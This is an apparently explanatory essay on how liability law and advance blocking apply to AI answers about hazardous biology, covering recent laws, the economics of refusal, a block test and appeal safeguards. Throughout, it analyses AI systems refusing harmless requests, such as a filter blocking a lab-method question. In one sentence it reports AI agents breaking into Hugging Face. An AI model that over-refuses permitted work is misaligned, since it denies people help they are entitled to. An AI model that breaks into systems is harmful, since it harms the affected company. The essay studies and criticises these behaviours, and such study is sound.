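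Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, a frontier AI safety law, in July, as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports. The law requires audits starting in 2028, which similar laws in California and New York don't, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed text of SB0315 doesn't give victims a right to sue over violations, but it preserves any rights they have under other laws. The safety plans that companies publish may still help victims in court, because a company that ignored its own plan would find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

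### The EU's product liability directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. People injured by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. If a case is so technical that it would be excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, a court can presume these things once the victim shows they are likely.

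The directive mostly doesn't cover harmful information. According to its preamble, information is not a product, and the rules don't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's top court had already ruled similarly in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper. The paper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, much as the American judges had ruled about the mushroom guide.

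An AI system differs from a newspaper because the system is a product under the directive. Someone hurt in an attack could argue that the defect was a broken safeguard, not the answer it let through. The directive supports part of this argument because a manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the victim merely because a third party's actions also contributed to the damage. European courts will have to decide whether such a claim is really about the product or about the information it provided. Models already on the market, such as Claude Fable 5.2, probably stay under the older 1985 law unless their developers substantially modify them.

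### How liability can cause refusals

All these designs make developers pay for harmful answers, but none makes them pay when a technician doesn't get a useful one. Henderson and colleagues write that if a company can't predict what its model will say about people, libel liability may encourage it to build a model that says only nice things about them, or nothing at all. That could hide the truth about a sexual predator or spoil a history lesson. Liability for hazardous answers in biology could similarly encourage a company to build a model that won't discuss viruses.

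The problem arises because most of an answer's benefit goes to people other than the developer. Suppose an answer is worth a total of $10 to the user and everyone who gains from the user's work, and has a one-in-100-million chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1, so the public is better off if the model answers. But the developer might earn only five cents from the answer. If it has a 50% chance of being held liable for any harm, it expects to pay 50 cents in damages, so refusing is more profitable. These numbers are invented, and a refusal that drives away a customer would cost the developer more than five cents.

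A developer refuses too much if its share of an answer's benefits is smaller than its share of the expected harm. In this example, it receives 0.5% of the benefit and bears 50% of the harm. Even in the trillion-dollar example, where liability covered only a tenth of the harm, it would refuse too much. If q were one in 100 instead of one in two, the developer would bear just 0.2% of that harm and would answer too much. So weak deterrence doesn't necessarily lead to too few refusals. Nobody knows the real shares well enough to tell which error a given liability rule would produce.

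Weil responds to fears that liability would slow innovation by arguing that if AI's benefits outweigh its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the risks through higher prices. This works when the customer gets most of the benefit. It works less well for a vaccine technician, whose patients benefit without paying for the AI, or for a flat monthly subscription, which charges the same for risky and safe answers.

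Negligence is better than strict liability in this respect, provided that the standard is clear and counts harmless requests blocked as well as dangerous ones missed. A developer that meets the standard doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it gains nothing by refusing more. A safe harbour could require companies to measure both kinds of error, and auditors could check the figures. If the standard were vague, cautious companies would refuse more than the law required to be sure they met it.

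A law can also exclude answers that add little danger. SB 3261 excluded information that was publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model, and the new Illinois law has a similar exclusion. Under such a rule, a developer would not be liable if its model repeated a textbook, but the words "substantially similar form" should still leave it responsible if the model assembled scattered facts into a working method. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does, would also protect ordinary medical and chemical answers, though not answers to the virology questions that companies already block most.

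Henderson and colleagues also argue that good-faith attempts to fix a model by removing false speech should not increase a company's liability, because if liability depends on what a company knew, it can be safer not to look for problems. The same protection for biology safeguards would let a company investigate its mistaken blocks, and loosen a filter that was stopping too much, without creating evidence for future plaintiffs. The protection would need limits, since a company that found a serious danger and did nothing should not be able to use its own research as a defence.

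Legislators could also encourage trusted access by reducing developers' liability for answers to properly vetted laboratories. The technician would then be a less risky customer than an anonymous member of the public, which would give the developer a financial reason to do the vetting. Ordering companies to answer harmless questions would be harder, because in the United States they could argue that the First Amendment protects their choice to refuse.

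## When is it justified to block an answer in advance?

The threat of damages does little to prevent a disaster that no developer could pay for. That is a reason to block some answers in advance, but it doesn't determine which ones. Economists have studied a similar choice for factories, roads and medicines, where a government can set safety rules beforehand or let victims sue afterwards.

### Shavell's four factors

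The Harvard law professor Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which method works better:

- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk;
- whether the people who cause harm could pay for all of it;
- whether they might never face a lawsuit;
- what each method costs to run.

He thought existing law broadly follows these factors. It leaves most ordinary accidents to liability but directly regulates serious hazards to health and the environment.

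Suppose a chatbot gives a driver a bad tip about replacing brake pads, and the car later hits a cyclist. No regulator could list every bad tip about cars, boilers and ladders. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm that happened, whereas a regulator also has to work out which precautions are worth their cost. The first factor therefore favours liability in the brake case.

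An AI developer knows most about its model and filters, a government may know more about who is trying to make weapons, and neither can reliably tell what a user who asks for dangerous virology information intends. This division of knowledge is a good argument against a long official list of forbidden questions, but a weaker one against a block that the developer designs, because the developer can use what it knows about the model.

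A large developer could easily compensate the cyclist. After an epidemic, neither the attacker nor the developer could pay for more than a fraction of the harm. Shavell mentions prison as a way to deter people who have no money to lose, but it won't deter an attacker who expects to die.

The driver probably still has the chat log, and the cyclist knows which car was involved. Biological harm can be much harder to trace. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States, and *Bioweapon.AI*, a history of biological attacks, notes that the main suspect's guilt remains contested. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* says only that the 1977 flu epidemic "likely" came from Soviet vaccine trials or a laboratory accident.

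Shavell proposes raising damages when injurers often escape liability. If courts hold only one in ten liable, they should charge that one ten times the harm. That would work for the cyclist's losses, but not for an epidemic that costs more than the developer owns even before the damages are multiplied.

The fourth factor favours liability in both cases, because liability creates legal costs only after someone is hurt, while a filter has to check every question. Those legal costs are high. Shavell (2008) cites estimates in the encyclopedia article *Liability for Accidents* that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Liability is therefore useless for a tip that ruins a $300 dishwasher, since nobody would sue. But checking every repair question in advance would cost far more than the ruined dishwashers are worth.

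All four factors therefore favour liability for the brake tip. For the virology answer, the second and third favour a block, and the harm could be large enough to outweigh the drawbacks of running one.

Blocking answers in advance can be combined with liability after the fact. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone, since regulators lack knowledge and injurers can escape paying. A developer could block a small class of answers and remain liable for carelessness in everything else. The block could then be less strict than if it were the only protection.

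### Four conditions for blocking information

Shavell's main examples are physical risks such as pollution. Requiring a factory to fit a smoke filter doesn't stop anyone from learning anything, so a block on information needs a stronger justification. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, support restricting what AI systems can do when later measures would not be enough, the possible harm is large, and the restriction can be aimed at misuse. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, ask how much a piece of information would help people who want to do harm, compared with everyone else. Their arguments support four conditions for blocking an answer in advance.

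An answer should be blocked in advance only if the harm it could cause is vast and hard to reverse. Anderljung and Hazell accept that society usually punishes crimes instead of taking away the means to commit them, partly because it is easier to judge what someone did than what they might do. Nuclear weapons are an exception because they are so hard to defend against that governments try to stop them from spreading.

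This condition also separates cases within biology. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to control mice reported a genetic change to mousepox that let it kill vaccinated animals. Lewis and colleagues feared that someone might make a similar change to smallpox, which could threaten civilisation. They thought the worst realistic use of a newly reported botulinum toxin was a terrorist attack, which would be terrible but do far less harm. They also argued that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more damage than overestimating it. That is sensible when the evidence is closely balanced, but without some estimate of the likelihood of harm it leads to the same reasoning Judge Warren used about the hydrogen bomb.

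An answer should also be blocked in advance only if it would add something the user couldn't easily get elsewhere. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle whose hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to reveal. A single piece matters less while many others are missing. Information is more hazardous if it can make up for something else an attacker lacks, such as money or equipment.

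How much risk an answer adds depends on the likely attackers. A few expert teams would probably discover an easy fact themselves, so publishing it adds little risk. But if there are many unskilled attackers, most of them might never work it out alone. A public chatbot serves both experts and beginners, so finding something in a journal doesn't show that explaining it to a beginner is harmless.

The third condition is that the developer can define the forbidden category narrowly. Lewis and colleagues warn that biology has no "bright lines" between safe and dangerous information, so every definition will catch some harmless questions. Anderljung and Hazell propose a way to judge whether it catches too many. In symbols, their test is

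(M × h) / (U × v) × (t × a) / (f × b)

Here M is the number of misuses, h is the average harm each would do, U is the number of legitimate uses, and v is their average value. The block catches a share t of the misuses and a share f of the legitimate uses. It removes a share a of the harm from each misuse it catches and a share b of the value from each legitimate use it catches. If the result is above 1, the block prevents more harm than it causes.

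The earlier hypothetical month had 100 dangerous requests and almost 10 million harmless ones. Suppose that answering a dangerous request does $100,000 of harm on average, a harmless answer is worth $1, and blocked users get nothing.

| | Narrow block | Broad block |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked | 95 | 99 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 100,000 | About 9 million |
| Harm prevented | $9.5 million | $9.9 million |
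| Value lost | $0.1 million | $9.0 million |
| Result of the test | 95 | 1.1 |
| Net benefit | $9.4 million | $0.9 million |

The broad block passes the test, but the public would be $8.5 million better off with the narrow one. A developer should therefore compare a proposed block with narrower ones as well as with no block.

The formula also shows the value of a fallback. If a weaker model gave harmless users 90% of the value and attackers no help, the broad block would cost $0.9 million instead of $9 million. A developer can't know h precisely, but it can calculate how large h would have to be to justify the block and judge whether that value is plausible.

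Finally, blocking should not hinder defence more than attack. A new botulinum toxin shows how it can. In 2013 its discoverers withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. That also limited the number of groups that could look for a treatment and made the danger harder to assess. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work.

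Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing hazardous information in whatever way most disadvantages the people likely to misuse it, which can mean checking who receives it. They add that disclosure can also help defend against natural threats, since keeping the bird flu results secret would have hindered the monitoring of wild birds.

### If open-weight models answer anyway

The strongest objection to blocking is that someone Claude refuses can ask an open-weight model instead. The refusal then wastes honest users' time and barely hinders an attacker. Every open-weight model that Constantinides and Quick tried answered their saponin question, which supports this objection.

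One reply is that open-weight models are less capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its overall index was 8 points, about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may be larger for some dangerous skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American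 models.

None of these figures covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. The gap probably also depends on how difficult the question is, since there was no visible gap on the saponin question. A block is easier to defend for help that only the strongest models can give.

A second reply is that delay itself is valuable. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A few months may be enough to fix a lot of software but is usually too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine. In biology, the delay helps only if someone uses it, for instance to improve disease monitoring or the checks on laboratory suppliers. The delay can't be extended once an open-weight model catches up, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

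People disagree about whether open-weight models make everyone safer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article answered that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, whereas a hospital can't. Biology has a similar imbalance, since a hospital can't vaccinate patients as quickly as a company can update software.

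The most convincing reply is that an attacker needs more than an answer. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says the gap between what AI can do on a computer and physical laboratory work is still a significant constraint. Governments and suppliers can therefore restrict the materials as well as the information.

DNA is one such material. Researchers often order it from companies that make it to specification. A company that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who is buying before it ships. Screening works whichever AI model helped with the design, including a modified one on a private computer. The company also has a delivery address and can contact the customer's institution, so it has better evidence of who is asking than a chatbot does.

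Anderljung and Hazell make a similar argument about chemicals. In 2021 two researchers altered a drug-discovery program to search for poisons, and within hours it listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules. They had built it from public data and software and ran it on an old laptop, so blocking one company's model could not have prevented this. Anderljung and Hazell still think controls on such models are worthwhile if they reduce the number of people able to do harm, but they expect other measures, such as screening orders for chemicals, to matter even more.

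A purchase can also reveal a plot that nobody would have noticed from what the plotter read. In 2018 German police stopped a man in Cologne who had made the poison ricin. According to *Bioweapon.AI*, the CIA had tipped them off about his large online order of castor seeds.

Screening DNA orders has gaps too. A buyer can go to the least careful supplier, and a new design may not match any sequence on a list of known ones. Screening also doesn't cover germs that someone can obtain whole. In 1984 members of a cult in Oregon poisoned 751 people with salmonella grown from a culture they had bought from a scientific supplier. Blocking answers and screening orders would each stop some attacks that the other missed, but better screening reduces what a developer gains from a very broad block.

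### Three requests

Suppose a pupil asks how a virus gets into a cell. The answer is in any school textbook and would barely help an attacker. A block would fail the first two conditions and affect a huge number of people. The developer should allow the answer. Most mistakes would only lose the pupil a few marks, and liability can deal with any that injure someone, as with the brake tip.

The saponin question, about a laboratory method for finding microbes in patients' samples, is less obvious. According to *Asking open models about molecular biology*, the researchers chose it partly because little had been published on how the method works, so the answer did add something that was hard to find elsewhere. But the method helps hospitals identify infections, including those from a deliberate attack, and it is hard to see how it could lead to a catastrophe. Blocking the answer would therefore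 hinder defence much more than attack.

The best system for this question is to answer everyone and rely on checks afterwards. The developer could keep records for a limited time and have trained staff review accounts whose questions form a worrying pattern. It would be liable if it ignored what the staff found. Anthropic's misuse cases showed that such reviews can catch things a filter misses.

The vaccine technician's request is harder to judge, because an attacker might also need to grow a virus. The egg method is old and well known, so a developer could reasonably explain it to anyone but reserve detailed troubleshooting for vetted laboratories.

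Suppose someone asks for help with making a virus spread more easily. The harm could be vast, and damages could not repair it. The category is fairly easy to describe, though people will dispute borderline cases. The least certain condition is that an AI's answer would add to the help already available. Some of the relevant science has been public since the bird flu papers of 2012, and the uplift trials don't show how much current models would add for someone with a laboratory.

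Blocking this request in advance is justified. Some honest researchers need related help, for example to recognise dangerous changes in wild birds, and they could get it through trusted access. But the developer should check that an outside body has reviewed both the project and the researcher, because well-meaning scientists can have accidents. If open-weight models came to give the same help, most of the reason for the block would disappear, and safety would depend more on controls on laboratories and materials.

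### Notice, reasons, appeal, error rates and an expiry date

Even a justified block will stop some people who have done nothing wrong. The safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* applied to government film censors, but a company could adopt similar ones voluntarily, and a government that required a block should have to provide them.

Users need notice whenever a filter blocks their question, passes it to a weaker model or shortens the answer. Without notice, a researcher may rely on an incomplete answer. But notice can also help attackers. Anderljung and Hazell point out that speed cameras work less well when drivers know where they are, and that tax authorities keep their methods of detecting fraud vague. A developer can reduce this problem by telling users that it blocked the question without saying exactly which words triggered the filter.

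The developer should still give a reason, such as "detailed virology methods". The notice that Constantinides and Quick received said that Opus 5.5 was more capable than earlier models and had "stronger safeguards as a result". That explains why the company has a filter, but not why it blocked a question about soap. With a short category name, users would know whether to reword the question, apply for vetting or complain, and an attacker wouldn't get much help from it.

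An appeal should go to someone who understands the subject and can answer within a day or two. A successful appeal should change how the filter treats all similar questions. The developer should have to justify the block; the user should not have to prove that the question is harmless. A panel outside the developer could decide disputes about a whole field, such as diagnostic methods, but it would need to see the developer's evidence in confidence.

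The developer should publish how often it blocks harmless requests in each field. An honest virologist's question should count as harmless even if it falls inside the forbidden category. Independent testers should measure how often dangerous requests get through. They could publish an overall figure and give the details only to the developer and the government, since a public list of weak spots would help attackers. Without both rates, nobody outside the developer can apply Anderljung and Hazell's test.

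Every block should also have an expiry date. Lewis and colleagues note that information can become more or less hazardous over time, for example when a laboratory technique gets cheaper. A model's help also becomes less distinctive as open-weight models improve. Since open-weight models lag by roughly four to seven months, a review every six months would be reasonable.

Each time a block expired, the developer would have to argue for renewing it, as supporters of England's Licensing Act had to, and show with current evidence that the block still met the conditions. If the developer could justify only part of the block, it would keep that part and lift the rest.
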